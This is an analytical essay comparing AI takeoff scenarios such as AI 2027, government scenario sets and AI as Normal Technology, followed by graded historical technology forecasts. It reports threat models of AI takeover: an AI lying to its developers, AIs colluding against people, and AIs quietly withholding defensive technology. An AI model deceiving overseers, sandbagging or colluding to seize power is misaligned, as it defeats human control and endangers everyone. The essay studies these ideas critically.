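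In the "slowdown" ending of the AI Futures Project's scenario, the committee instead votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain brings in several dozen outside researchers, who catch Agent-4 lying and shut it down. Its replacement, Safer-1, reasons in English that people can read and speeds up research 20×, compared with 70× for Agent-4. The president uses an emergency law to shut down the AI projects of five American rivals and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain, whose share of the world's supply rises from 20 to 50 percent. DeepCent has caught up by December 2027, and the first talks with China produce nothing. OpenBrain has an aligned successor by January 2028. The two countries reach a deal later that year, and people stay in control.

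More than the AI changes in *AI 2027*, but Alexander described the middle of the scenario in almost exactly the critics' terms. In *My Takeaways From AI 2027* (2025), speaking only for himself, he wrote that the takeoff leaves "a data center full of superintelligences in a world which is otherwise unchanged". He meant mainly the physical economy. The AI 2027 team expects AI to improve through better software on much the same chips, so within a year or so it passes human level before anybody has to build factories or change regulations. When they later estimate how fast the AIs automate the economy, they start with full superintelligences in an ordinary human world, rather than slightly better AIs in a world that slightly worse ones had already reorganised. They apply this argument from speed to laws as well. Alexander thought there would be no time for a grassroots campaign or safety legislation,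 so the outcome would depend on a few company insiders.

Politics changes in *AI 2027* but has little effect. Voters turn against OpenBrain, Congress investigates it, and allies accuse America of creating a rogue AI, yet in the race ending none of this alters what OpenBrain builds. In the slowdown ending, the committee's decision is partly due to "immense public pressure". But its authors wrote that ending by asking what would most likely leave humans in control, so it is weak evidence that they expected the public to prevail.

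The treatment of rivals is also uneven. DeepCent spies, nationalises, falls behind and catches up, while the other American companies mostly trail OpenBrain until, in one ending, the government closes their projects. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) revisits this, starting from the observation that several companies were competing for the lead at the start of 2026, and gives OpenBrain two American rivals only one month behind. The original scenario, according to Alexander, simply assumes that AI models anyone can download stay a year or two behind the leaders, so a takeoff that lasts a year or two is over before they catch up.

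### Scenarios in sets

Several institutions have published sets of scenarios instead of a single story, which lets them vary the background from one to the next.

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels, published five scenarios in July 2025. *The future of AI* arranges them by how fast AI progresses and by whether one actor or many control the most advanced systems, though CFG admits that these dimensions "are not precisely defined". Each scenario opens with a list of assumptions and has two endings. "Plateau" is the most useful for testing the complaint, because a great deal still happens even though AI capability nearly stops improving. A trade war between America and China drives up the cost of data centres, America slides towards recession, and investment dries up. European companies catch up, and small models that run on phones and laptops spread.

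In one ending of Plateau, a company called FrontierAI finally succeeds in training a reliable AI agent in 2027, after an enormous training run. Four months later a rival, OmniAI, releases a comparable model that anyone can download, with built-in protections against misuse. Outsiders break the protections in December. Ransomware then hits retailers and town halls, protesters fill the major capitals, and by mid-2028 the American, European and Chinese governments have banned the open release of large models. New defensive AI reaches the market at about the same time, and small businesses have to buy it. Every condition changes in this ending, and the governments and defenders take roughly half a year to respond.

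The Government Office for Science built its 2026 scenarios from six critical uncertainties, factors it judged both important and hard to predict, and scored each from 1 to 5 in every scenario. The first two scenarios have the lowest score for capability. In "Slow Burn", people keep AI under tight control and few lose their jobs. In "Open Frontier", many companies and countries compete at the frontier, attackers generally outpace defenders, and firms in the most exposed sectors lay off junior staff. The next two scenarios both score 3 for capability. Unemployment stays stable in "Augmented Growth" but reaches recession levels in "Transformation Economy", where two American companies hold nearly all of the market. Each pair holds capability constant, the reverse of a single-factor scenario, so readers can see how much depends on the other factors.

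Only one scenario, "Take-Off", has the top score for capability, and it also has the lowest scores for security and international cooperation. The set therefore does not show how an equally fast takeoff would go if governments cooperated. "Take-Off" shares many details with *AI 2027*, including a leaked memo about the leading AI, late and limited access for America's closest intelligence allies, and companies that pay people to record their screens for training data, so the two should not count as independent judgements that events would go this way.

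The office states several of its simplifications. Its scenarios leave out British policy and generally assume that more capable AI will be more widely adopted. It concedes that law, culture or restricted access could prevent this, and that fewer jobs would then be lost.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), the one work here from an AI developer, states most clearly what it leaves out. The paper, by 14 researchers affiliated with Google DeepMind, examines how AI might progress from human level to superintelligence (ASI). To count as ASI, a system would have to outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years. The paper describes four routes: more computing power, new methods, large groups of cooperating AIs, and AI that improves itself. A footnote excludes forecasts about robotics and about legal and regulatory constraints,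 and the paper also leaves open what work would look like after AGI.

Even so, Genewein and colleagues' main projection is about economics as much as capability. Each year, hardware gets about 1.5 times better for its price, spending on it grows 2.5-fold, and algorithms become about three times as efficient. Together these multiply effective computing power about 11-fold a year, which they round down to 10. They then suppose that investment stops growing and the best AI gets no better. The cost of a given AI task would still fall at least fourfold a year, so a task that takes $1 billion of computing today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. They call the result "Cognitive Industrialization" and think some degree of it is highly plausible even if capability stalls.

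They also list regulation, accidents and public backlash among the things that could slow AI down, and say that military and economic competition might override them. But they don't work out when any of this would happen or who would do it.

### Starting from the consequences

Some writers take growing capability largely as given and study how society changes around it. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that people could lose control of their societies without any sudden leap in capability or any AI that plots against them. Firms replace workers with AI because competitors do, so households earn a smaller share of income and matter less as customers. Governments that get their revenue from AI companies and their security from machines need citizens less as taxpayers and soldiers, so they have less reason to listen to them. Culture also changes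 as AI produces more of it. Each change makes the others harder to resist. In this account, capability only has to rise steadily, and almost all the danger comes from how firms, states and the public respond.

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, of the research organisation Forethought, examine technologies other than AI in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They think AI could drive a century's worth of technological progress in a decade. They ask the reader to imagine the discoveries of the last hundred years arriving in ten, while people and institutions still make decisions at their usual speed. At about the same time, people would have to make decisions about new weapons, digital minds, space settlement and new ways of seizing power. MacAskill and Moorhouse explicitly assume that human decision-making stays slow, and this assumption creates much of the problem they describe.

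*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, lets wages and capital change in response to AI. It divides human work into tasks of differing complexity and assumes that machines can do increasingly complex ones. Wages then depend on how fast automation pushes workers into fewer tasks compared with how fast investment makes the remaining human work scarcer and more valuable.

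Suppose a product takes ten tasks in equal amounts, and one worker gets through as much as one machine. There are 100 workers and 100 machines, and the machines can do five of the tasks. The machines do those five, the workers do the other five, and output is 20 units. New software then lets the machines do eight of the tasks. The remaining two occupy only 40 workers, so the other 60 do work that a machine could do, and no worker can earn more than a machine costs. Output is still 20. If investors then raise the number of machines to 400, output rises to 50 and the two human tasks occupy all 100 workers, whose wages can recover. A scenario that improved the software but kept the number of machines fixed would show only the fall in wages.

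Korinek and Suh find that wages could rise forever if there are always enough tasks too complex for machines. Wages collapse once machines can do every task, because no amount of investment then makes workers scarce again. Their analysis leaves out rival laboratories, wars and elections.

*AI 2040: Plan A* almost reverses the single-factor scenario by delaying superintelligence for ten years while the rest of the world changes. According to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of an interview with Kokotajlo, his median estimate for the full automation of AI research is the end of 2028, and the plan aims to replace the race that would follow with slower, more open development. Axios quotes the authors as wanting "multiple companies across multiple countries" to approach superintelligence gradually, so that none gets far ahead.

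Readers' comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement quote some of the plan's details: presidential candidates try out "increasingly dramatic ideas" about AI, governments negotiate limits on robot production, and citizens receive a dividend. World output still grows about 200-fold during the 2030s, or roughly 70 percent a year. The table below omits the plan because it is a recommendation rather than a forecast.

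### What changes and what stays fixed

The table codes the works that track the growth of capability itself. For CFG, it covers the Plateau scenario. Each cell gives the code and the evidence for it.

| Condition | *Situational Awareness* | *AI 2027* | CFG, Plateau | Genewein and colleagues | Government Office for Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival developers | Changes: China builds and steals to catch up | Changes: China steals Agent-2 | Changes: a rival matches the leader in four months | Fixed, unstated: treats AI progress as a whole | Changes: two dominant firms in one scenario, many competitors in another |
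| Defensive and other technologies | Changes: superintelligence brings robots and new weapons | Changes, mostly from 2028: robots, drones, medicines | Changes: defensive AI reaches the market | Fixed, stated: excludes forecasts about robotics | Changes: defenders keep up in some scenarios only |
| Governments | Changes: a national AGI project | Changes: officials help oversee OpenBrain | Changes: bans on releasing large models | Changes, as a possibility: regulators slow AI down | Changes abroad; British policy fixed, stated |
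| Firms and adoption | Changes: vast investment | Changes: firms adopt AI agents, and hiring of programmers nearly stops | Changes: coding agents become routine | Changes: AI work becomes a cheap commodity | Changes: adoption scores run from 1 to 5 |
| Public opinion and labour | Fixed, unstated: little about workers or voters | Changes: protests and 60 percent disapproval | Changes: protests in major capitals | Fixed, stated: leaves the future of work open | Changes: unemployment stable in one scenario, at recession level in another |
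| Outside shocks | Fixed, stated: notes the risk over Taiwan | Fixed, unstated: no major shock unrelated to AI | Changes: trade war and recession | Fixed, unstated: considers accidents involving AI, but not unrelated shocks | Changes in two scenarios: market crash, conflict in East Asia |

These codes are judgements, and another reader could reasonably change several. The hardest cell to code is technology in *AI 2027*. It counts as changing because robots and drones transform the world after 2027, but defensive technology hardly matters during the takeoff. The AI Futures Project says that copies of Agent-2 could exploit flaws in software "faster than defenders can respond", and says little about what the software's owners do with the AI they already have. Someone who coded only the takeoff months might mark this cell as fixed, and perhaps also the cell for firms, since the largest economic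 changes come later.

Public opinion in *AI 2027* is similarly hard to classify. It changes by any ordinary measure, but in the race ending it barely affects the course of events. A stricter reader could count only the conditions that affect events, and by that test *AI 2027* is closer to the scenarios that critics complain about.

The government cell for Genewein and colleagues could be filled in either way, because they exclude legal constraints in one place and discuss regulation at length in another. Their treatment of rivals is also debatable, because they never follow a particular company and so don't show one leaving the others behind.

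The overall pattern holds after these changes. Every work in the table lets firms change, so none holds all six conditions fixed. Three of the five leave out outside shocks, two leave out the public and labour, and only one leaves out rivals. Omitting shocks is understandable in a single story. If shocks such as pandemics, banking crises and major wars came once a decade on average, the chance of at least one in the 33 months from April 2025 to the end of 2027 would be about 24 percent, so the most likely path contains none. That defence is weaker for a set of scenarios, since one of them could include a shock.

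The Government Office for Science scenarios include shocks only where AI progress is slow. In "Slow Burn", a market crash accompanies the slowdown. In "Open Frontier", a conflict in East Asia helps cause the slowdown by cutting the supply of chips. The market crashes in both scenarios are arguably not outside shocks, since the one in "Open Frontier" starts when cheap AI undercuts the leading developers. CFG's trade war and recession also come with stalled progress. No scenario in the table combines a fast takeoff with a major outside shock, such as a war over Taiwan halfway through. "Take-Off" mentions conflict over supply chains only as a risk for the 2030s.

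## The dispute over whether rivals, defences and politics keep up

Even if every background condition in a scenario changes, the leading AI can remain unopposed because the changes are too small or come too late. Critics of the AI Futures Project's scenarios have mostly argued about whether this outcome is believable.

In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025) accepted the scenario's dates for the sake of argument, though he expects superhuman AI to arrive later. He objected that in the scenario the leading AI gains "godlike economic and destructive powers" while everyone else's ability to produce things and protect themselves stays roughly the same. One of the scenario's infographics shows cures for cancer and ageing by 2029, but in mid-2030 an engineered pandemic kills almost everyone. Buterin found it implausible that medicine could advance so far and leave people no better protected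 against infection.

### How much protection is enough

Buterin lists defences that people are already developing, including air filters, germ-killing ultraviolet light, tests that detect infection within hours, and ways of strengthening the immune system. He guesses roughly that cleaner air could cut transmission 4-fold, early warning and quarantine 3-fold, and stronger immunity 1.5-fold. Multiplying these, he puts the overall cut at perhaps 10- to 20-fold. He says this would stop every existing airborne disease from spreading, "even measles".

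Measles is a good test because it spreads so easily. Its *basic reproduction number*, the average number of people that one infected person infects when nobody is immune, is usually estimated at 12 to 18. An outbreak dies out if measures push that number below 1.

| Cut in transmission | Measles, starting from 12 | Measles, starting from 18 |
|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| 18-fold | 0.67 | 1.0 |
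| 20-fold | 0.6 | 0.9 |

The claim about measles therefore holds at the top of Buterin's range and fails at the bottom. His 18-fold figure only just reaches the threshold if each measles case would otherwise infect 18 people. Because most people are already immune to measles, a smaller cut in transmission would be enough, but few people would be immune to a new disease.

Multiplying the three cuts also assumes that they don't overlap. Suppose that a person with measles would infect 14 people in public buildings and 4 at home. Cleaner air in public buildings reduces the 14 to 0.5, which cuts the total from 18 to 4.5, or 4-fold. Staying at home after a positive test, on its own, reduces the 14 to 2, which cuts the total to 6, or 3-fold. Together, the two measures leave almost nobody to infect in public but still 4 people at home. Add the 1.5-fold gain in immunity and the total is about 2.7,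 a cut of less than 7-fold, and the disease still spreads. (The numbers are invented, and filters at home would help.)

But even a cut in transmission too small to stop an outbreak slows it and gives people more time. With a reproduction number of 18, a single case leads to about 5,800 new cases in the third round of infection, compared with about 6 when the number is 1.8. That delay is enough for Buterin's argument against a sudden and complete defeat. He argues that if an attack would probably fail at least in part, an AI that already holds a powerful position has good reason not to try. He doesn't claim that people would come through an engineered pandemic unharmed.

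Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, conceded part of this. He thought events would probably be messier than the scenario, which he and his co-authors had been under pressure to keep short and simple. But he expected people to lose a messier war too, if the American government and the company that built the AI had trusted it until then. Even if France had a power grid that no AI could hack, it would still have to defeat an army of robots and drones built in the world's two largest economies.

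### Who builds the defences

Buterin reasons that if the strongest AI can cover fields and forests with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can install some sensors, lamps and filters. His critics mainly reply that the second-strongest AI would be on the same side as the strongest. The researcher Abram Demski, commenting on Kokotajlo's post, pointed out that in the scenario all defensive technology would come from AI, and the best AIs all belong to one coalition. If a defence would hinder a takeover, those AIs could fail to produce it or produce a poor version.

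Kokotajlo therefore saw no contradiction between the cures and humanity's defeat. He imagined that during 2028 the leading companies and their AIs would absorb their competitors, partner with them or drive them out of business. The AIs that cured cancer would then be the same ones that planned the takeover, and they could cure cancer without improving anybody's air filters. He called this his "headcanon" because he didn't recall the scenario covering it. This reasonably explains why rivals don't matter, but readers of the race ending couldn't have known it, so Buterin was right that the scenario held an important condition fixed without a stated reason.

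The next question was how far behind an independent rival could be and still help. Kokotajlo feared that six months would be too far. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader, but at least one of them would also need a trustworthy AI, and he expected making it trustworthy to take more than three months. Tom Davidson, who studies AI takeoff, replied that six months seems fine when building physical infrastructure and taking over the world would take years. In the scenario, the pandemic comes roughly two years after Agent-5 goes on sale, so a rival six months behind would have at least a year to prepare with a comparable system. Davidson's reply is strong if the bottleneck is installing equipment, but weaker if the leading AI can use its head start to sabotage the rival or think of an attack the rival has not prepared for.

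Davidson also doubted that an AI could quietly neglect defence. A company could ask its AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects and ask human experts for their own 50. If the AI missed a great idea on the experts' list, that would be some evidence that it was holding back, and the company could train it to stop. Kokotajlo compared this with the way the public treats OpenAI. He said outside experts could list the ten best ways for the company to avoid concentrating power in its own hands, and quite possibly it is doing none of them, but there is no consensus that this proves bad intentions. Lukas Finnveden, another researcher, thought the comparison unfair because a company where everyone wanted the defensive work done would have far more influence over its AI than a few non-profits have over OpenAI. Kokotajlo granted this, but he had been imagining a company where the leaders trusted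 the AI and only a few junior employees were suspicious. His reply to Buterin therefore depends on the leaders' trust in the AI as well as on what the AI can do.

Having many rival AIs might not prevent a takeover. Demski noted that even hundreds of companies would train their AIs with similar methods and data, so the AIs could share faults. Finnveden expected several untrustworthy AIs to cooperate against people and divide the gains. Davidson answered that any one of them could inform on the others in return for a reward. He added that people can back their offers with contracts and courts, whereas AIs plotting to break the law would have less reason to believe one another's promises. Finnveden favoured trying such deals, but he thought it less than 50 percent likely that people would offer AIs a large share of all future resources, even if doing so would prevent a takeover. Nobody has observed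 superintelligent AIs bargaining, so these arguments all rest on intuition.

Yudkowsky, who had not yet read Buterin's post, argued from experience. He said that heavy use of chatbots seemed to be feeding some people's delusions, and asked why nobody had already built an AI that talks people out of them. His example shows that a defence can be technically possible and still not exist, because somebody has to want it and pay for it. Buterin wants people to have their own AI that warns them when a more powerful one is manipulating them, but he admits that getting everyone to use one in time would be very difficult. He thinks it might be enough to equip the politicians, civil servants and programmers who make the important decisions. Kokotajlo replied that nobody could supply them with a trustworthy AI in 2028.

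### Repairing software

Buterin's argument is stronger for software than for buildings, because a fix can be copied with almost no effort. He expects defenders to win eventually, once developers can run a superintelligent bug-finder on their code before releasing it. He expects some flaws to remain in software that nobody considers critical, and in cases where people can't specify exactly what they want a program to do. His evidence is thin for so large a claim. He extrapolates from a falling rate of bugs per thousand lines of code, using a survey that he had an AI research tool compile.

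Buterin also makes an argument that doesn't depend on a trend. *AI 2027* describes 100 million superintelligent copies working at thousands of times human speed. If they couldn't write secure code for the systems that keep people alive, he says, superintelligence would be much less powerful than the scenario assumes. The argument is sound about what the copies would be able to do, but it leaves open whether they would be working for the defenders.

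Even a defender who finds a flaw first has to get the repair installed. Suppose researchers use an AI to find a serious flaw in software that runs most websites, and the developers publish a repair the next day. Attackers can learn from the repair where the flaw was, and an AI could help them build an attack within hours. Websites that install the repair at once are safe, but those that take a month are in more danger than before, unless attackers already knew about the flaw. Better bug-finding helps these websites only if their owners also install repairs faster.

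### Politics at home

*AI 2040: Plan A*, the AI Futures Project's proposal for an American and Chinese slowdown, drew a related complaint from a consultant who had worked part-time for the project for a year, mostly criticising drafts. The project asked him to publish his remaining objections when the plan came out in July 2026. He disclosed that he had been paid and said the project had not reviewed what he wrote.

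He thinks the plan assumes too readily that the two countries will race. Well before superintelligence, he expects AI to cause serious political disruption inside both, making their leaders wary of going faster. In the United States, Republicans remember a decade of censorship on social media and fear the same from AI, while Democrats fear the power of entrepreneurs such as Elon Musk. In China, the Communist Party can use AI for surveillance, but ordinary people with powerful AI would also have new ways to express discontent. He thinks a treaty would be sturdier if it grew out of laws that each country already had, and that one imposed from the top could help those in power strengthen their control at home.

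His historical evidence is the Cold War, when conflicts over civil rights and Vietnam absorbed much of America's attention and the most intense racing was in the fairly isolated space programme. But despite these conflicts, the United States had built a stockpile of about 31,000 nuclear warheads by 1967. Domestic turmoil evidently doesn't prevent an arms race, at least when a government can run it without much help from the public. AI might be harder to develop that way because it affects so many people's jobs.

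The consultant also found it hard to tell which parts of the plan its authors wanted and which they only thought realistic. Even under the slowdown, the world makes "five centuries in five years" of progress and hands control to AIs in 2040. He doubted that anyone wants change that fast. If the authors would prefer a slower pace but think it politically impossible, they have assumed a limit on political change that the story doesn't state.

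His last objection was that the plan accepted a sharp takeoff too uncritically. He thinks people shown today's AI test scores 10 or 20 years ago would have imagined AIs with enormous political power, or at least the loss of a large share of office jobs. He found the effects so far underwhelming, apart from the revenues of AI companies, and guessed at several reasons. AIs may rely more on memorisation than people do and so cope less well with unfamiliar work. Slow steps elsewhere in a business may hold everything up. It may also be hard to combine many clever contributions into lasting progress, as psychology's replication problems suggest. He expects control over AI to matter about as much in 10 to 20 years as control over the American or Chinese military does now, which would be a very fast change but well short of world domination.

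Kokotajlo replied that he sympathised with the criticisms in general but rejected the word "uncritically". He had been publishing forecasts of AI's effects on society, as well as its capabilities, since 2021. He had overestimated some effects, notably AI-powered persuasion, and underestimated others, including AI companies' revenue. He also argued that a company's use of AI to speed up its own research is already a real-world effect, and probably the most important one.

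Another commenter questioned whether the gap was so mysterious, arguing that someone who knew in advance that AIs could reliably do programming tasks of about three hours might have predicted roughly the $100 billion in revenue that AI companies now earn from coding. The commenter thought exam-style tests had misled people because they underestimated how easily a fairly narrow system could pass them. The consultant replied that systems able to pass nearly all the old tests at once are hardly narrow by the standards of a decade ago.

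So the size of the gap depends on how one measures capability. Kokotajlo's point about research also shows why a gap in the wider economy doesn't settle the argument about takeoff. AI could speed up its own development by transforming the work of a few companies, even if most offices changed little.

### Whether self-improvement sweeps institutions aside

The best-known case for slow change is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed a great deal. They expect the largest economic and social effects to take decades because each of three stages has its own speed limits: developing new AI methods, building products with them, and adopting those products.

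Kokotajlo's team answered later that year in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. Narayanan and Kapoor had looked at about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour, such as whether a prisoner will reoffend, and found that most still relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods. A more complex tool, for predicting sepsis in hospital patients, had done well in its maker's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice. The AI Futures Project replied that these users are the most cautious, and that the most aggressive users set the pace. While hospitals deliberated over sepsis software, 76 percent of doctors in one study were using ChatGPT to help with clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their institutions.

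Narayanan and Kapoor had a partial answer to such figures in their original essay, which cited a study from August 2024. It found that 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of all working hours, or an average of 12 to 84 minutes per worker in a 40-hour week. The AI Futures Project objected that time is a poor measure of importance, since an official could take a tariff formula from a chatbot in one sitting. Brief use can influence a major decision, but it doesn't show that a hospital or a ministry has reorganised its work.

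The AI Futures Project considers most firms nearly irrelevant to its argument, which depends on three groups of users: AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies face little regulation and already know how to use their own systems, so little stops them from using AI to build better AI. The project argues that once they have superintelligence, they can use it to tackle the remaining obstacles, for example by influencing officials to cut red tape.

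Narayanan and Kapoor replied in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, that this missed their main reason for doubt. They said that many of the limits on an AI's power lie outside the AI, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. American air traffic control, for instance, still uses mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of the delay are well known. Narayanan and Kapoor added that many of these limits *should* lie outside the AI, which makes their position partly a recommendation.

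To see how such a limit works, suppose a new drug takes four years of laboratory research and six years of clinical trials. If AI makes the research 100 times faster, the total falls from 10 years to just over six. Making the research a million times faster would save only another two weeks. Most of the remaining gain then depends on regulators, however capable the AI is. If they also find a safe way to complete the trials in two years, the total falls to about two years.

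Self-improvement alone therefore doesn't make institutional limits irrelevant. It would if the AI could also persuade, buy off, deceive or overpower the people who maintain them, as happens in *AI 2027*. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI could do this, partly because they expect it to be no better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. The AI Futures Project sees no reason why persuasion should peak at the level of the best humans, since exceptional people have often surpassed the previous best.

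The limits are also weakest inside the AI companies, where an AI that writes better training code can be used without a clinical trial. Narayanan and Kapoor still expect the most capable systems to need long experience of the real world. They point out that self-driving cars took over two decades because safety limited how quickly engineers could expand each round of testing. The AI Futures Project replied that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the delay may only reflect how inefficiently current AIs learn from experience.

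The two camps later compared their views in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They agreed that AI will remain a normal technology until it can learn, adapt and work independently as well as the best people, and that if companies develop and deploy such a system within a decade, the result will not be normal. Narayanan and Kapoor conceded that their whole thesis might be wrong, especially if AI achieved self-improvement. At an earlier two-day workshop, members of both camps had looked for strongly held disagreements about the near future and found none. A few more years of ordinary progress might therefore fit both views equally well.

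By November 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan were giving self-improvement much more attention. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) made measuring progress towards it part of their new organisation's research programme. They reported that in their first tests expert reviewers had rejected the research papers AI agents produced, and that AI was improving much faster on tasks with checkable answers than on open-ended ones. They planned to repeat the tests with newer models.

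Kapoor and colleagues also criticised two opposite habits. Some people assume that superintelligence will sweep every institution aside, so they hardly study institutions. Others treat existing professions, rules and organisations as fixed, and expect AI to adapt to them. On drug development, the first group promises rapid cures and the second replies that clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues think it is more useful to ask whether trials can safely become faster. Both habits are forms of single-factor thinking because they ignore how institutions might change in response to AI. Kapoor and colleagues still expect people and organisations to set the pace, but this is a starting assumption that their tests have not established.

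### How people respond to what they expect

What people believe about AI can also affect how it develops. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that disagreements about whether AI will transform society rest largely on assumptions about history and technological change, which technical knowledge cannot settle. As an example, they cite a claim about how people behave. The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge argued in 1993 that superintelligent machines would bring such an advantage that people would do anything to build them first. Fisher and Severini add that believing in such a future creates pressure to get there first, and the AI Futures Project's consultant feared that talk of a race with China would have the same effect.

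The belief might also have the opposite effect. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, expects that fear of advanced AI could provoke enough resistance to slow, redirect or stop its development before the technology arrives. He calls such a break a "social singularity". It resembles a bank run, in which customers who expect a bank to fail cause the failure by withdrawing their money, except that here the expectation could prevent the predicted outcome.

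Jedlička uses this idea against scenarios in which people lose control slowly, including *Gradual Disempowerment*. He argues that these scenarios extend technical and economic trends but assume that present attitudes will persist, so society slides towards disaster with little opposition. They include feedback that makes the danger worse but leave out feedback that would hold it back. One model he cites, by Ishizaki and Sugiyama, explicitly assumes "no external disruptions" apart from limited resources, but more often the assumption is tacit.

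Jedlička describes several ways attitudes could change. Workers who lose their jobs may organise, and many would be skilled professionals, better placed to do so than earlier victims of automation. People whose livelihoods depend on AI may organise on the other side. Some users will grow attached to AI companions and defend them, while others will resent systems that seem to limit their freedom. Responses will also differ by country. He thinks the European Union's job protections and social security might absorb job losses more peacefully, and that China's government could control both the technology and what people hear about it.

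His historical examples support his argument less than he suggests. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers did the same in the 1830s, but Jedlička himself says that the direct impact was often short-lived. These revolts show that people don't accept disruption passively, so it is fair to criticise a scenario that leaves resistance out, but they aren't evidence that resistance changes the outcome. His more recent example is the 2023 strike by Hollywood writers, who demanded protection from AI and whose employers still needed them.

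*Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people lose their leverage as AI replaces them as workers and soldiers. Jedlička reports the paper's claim that AI-equipped security forces would hold off a revolution, but thinks it treats the possibility of conflict too briefly. The two positions are compatible if the outcome depends on timing. Resistance has its best chance while people are still hard to replace, so it matters whether they become alarmed early enough.

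Jedlička can't say when that would be. He offers his historical analogies as a guide to what might happen, and leaves the question of when each mechanism becomes decisive to later researchers. He acknowledges that events could follow the gradual scenarios for years or decades before unrest breaks out, and that a failed revolt could leave those in power stronger.

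## Past technology forecasts and the changes they missed

Nobody can yet check most of these claims about AI, but many forecasts about telephones, aircraft and computers are old enough to check. A failed forecast supports the complaint about single-factor thinking only if the technology arrived more or less as expected and the prediction still went wrong because something else changed.

### Forecasts graded in bulk

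In *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, the historian George Wise (1976) compared predictions Americans made in those fifty years with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were coming true. Predictions about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself. General technical expertise helped slightly at best, and expertise in the particular field didn't help.

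Critics of single-factor scenarios would expect a technology's effects to be harder to predict than its arrival, but part of the difference in success rates may be arithmetic, because an effect can't happen unless its technology arrives. A low success rate for effects therefore doesn't show whether forecasters were more often wrong about the invention or about what followed it. Suppose half of all predicted inventions appear, and 80 percent of their predicted effects follow. Then 40 of every 100 predictions about effects come true. Of the 60 that fail, 50 fail because the invention never appeared, and at most 10 because people, firms or governments responded in a way the forecaster hadn't considered. If instead 90 percent of inventions appear but only half of their predicted effects follow, the success rate is similar, at 45 percent, but 45 of the 55 failures come after the invention has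 arrived.

Wise also found no significant difference in accuracy between predictions of a continuing status quo and predictions of change. If forecasters had gone wrong mainly by expecting too little change, their predictions of continuity should have been less accurate. This is only a partial test, because it covers questions that forecasters considered, such as whether horses would stay on the roads, but leaves out assumptions they never wrote down.

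The most famous graded forecasts come from *The Year 2000* (1967), by Anthony Wiener and Herman Kahn, one of the founders of scenario planning. The book lists 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002) reviewed the list in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* with the help of eight experts, who rated each item from 1 ("a truly remarkable prediction") to 5 ("What were they thinking?"). Muehlhauser (2016) explains in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"* that a forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower. About 45 percent of the forecasts met that standard.

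The experts gave their best ratings to cheap worldwide communication, the widespread use of computers in business, satellite broadcasts to homes, and lasers. A notice of the study, also called *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002), lists nine fields, including aerospace, health, defence and lifestyle. About 80 percent of the forecasts in computers and communication were right, but no more than about half were right in any other field. If 20 of the 100 forecasts had been about computers and communication, 16 of them would have been right, compared with 29 of the other 80, or 36 percent.

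The four items with the worst ratings failed for quite different reasons. Two predicted human hibernation, one for hours or days and the other for months or years. Nobody found a way to do it, and thinking harder about politics would not have made either forecast more accurate.

Another forecast predicted the use of nuclear explosives for digging, mining and generating power. Much of the technology existed. In 1962 American engineers blasted a crater about 100 metres deep in the Nevada desert with a single bomb. But people objected to the fallout, the economics looked poor, and the government closed the programme in the 1970s. The last of the four predicted cheap and reasonably effective defence against ballistic missiles. It failed partly because intercepting missiles proved very hard, and partly because the American and Soviet governments signed a treaty in 1972 that tightly limited such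 defences.

### What Kahn and Wiener thought they were doing

Kahn and Wiener said they would probably accept 90 to 95 percent of the predictions on their list. This most naturally means they expected 90 to 95 of the innovations to arrive, about twice as many as did. Muehlhauser considers a more lenient reading, in which they gave most items a "great likelihood" of perhaps 65 to 90 percent. Even if they had given 90 of the items a 65 percent chance and the rest no chance, they should have expected 58 or 59 to arrive.

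Muehlhauser prefers the natural reading because the book also lists 25 "less likely" developments. Kahn and Wiener called these "even money bets, give or take a factor of five", which means odds between 1:5 and 5:1, or probabilities between about 17 and 83 percent. If every item on the main list was more likely than all of these, each main-list item needed a probability above about 83 percent. By comparison, untrained people who say they are 90 percent sure of their answers to fairly hard general-knowledge questions tend to be right 70 to 80 percent of the time.

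The list of innovations was a small part of the book, which consists mostly of what Kahn and Wiener called *surprise-free projections* and variations on them. A surprise-free projection extends current trends as carefully as current knowledge allows and assumes that no great crisis interrupts them. Kahn and Wiener knew that assumption was doubtful, and wrote that perhaps the most surprising outcome over twenty or thirty years would be "an absence of surprises". Such a projection, they explained, could be more probable than any of 999 alternatives and still have a probability well below one percent.

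Kahn and Wiener stated what they were holding fixed and warned that the assumption became "increasingly untenable" beyond the next decade. Muehlhauser accepts that it would be unfair to grade these projections as forecasts. In a related essay, Kahn sorted conditions by how readily they change. He called language and religion relatively stable, said that population, technology and national output change slowly, and classed the outcomes of some wars as accidental. A scenario writer could use such a list to decide what to hold fixed and for how long, but a writer describing a fast AI takeoff would have to move technology out of the slow group.

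### Other graded forecasters

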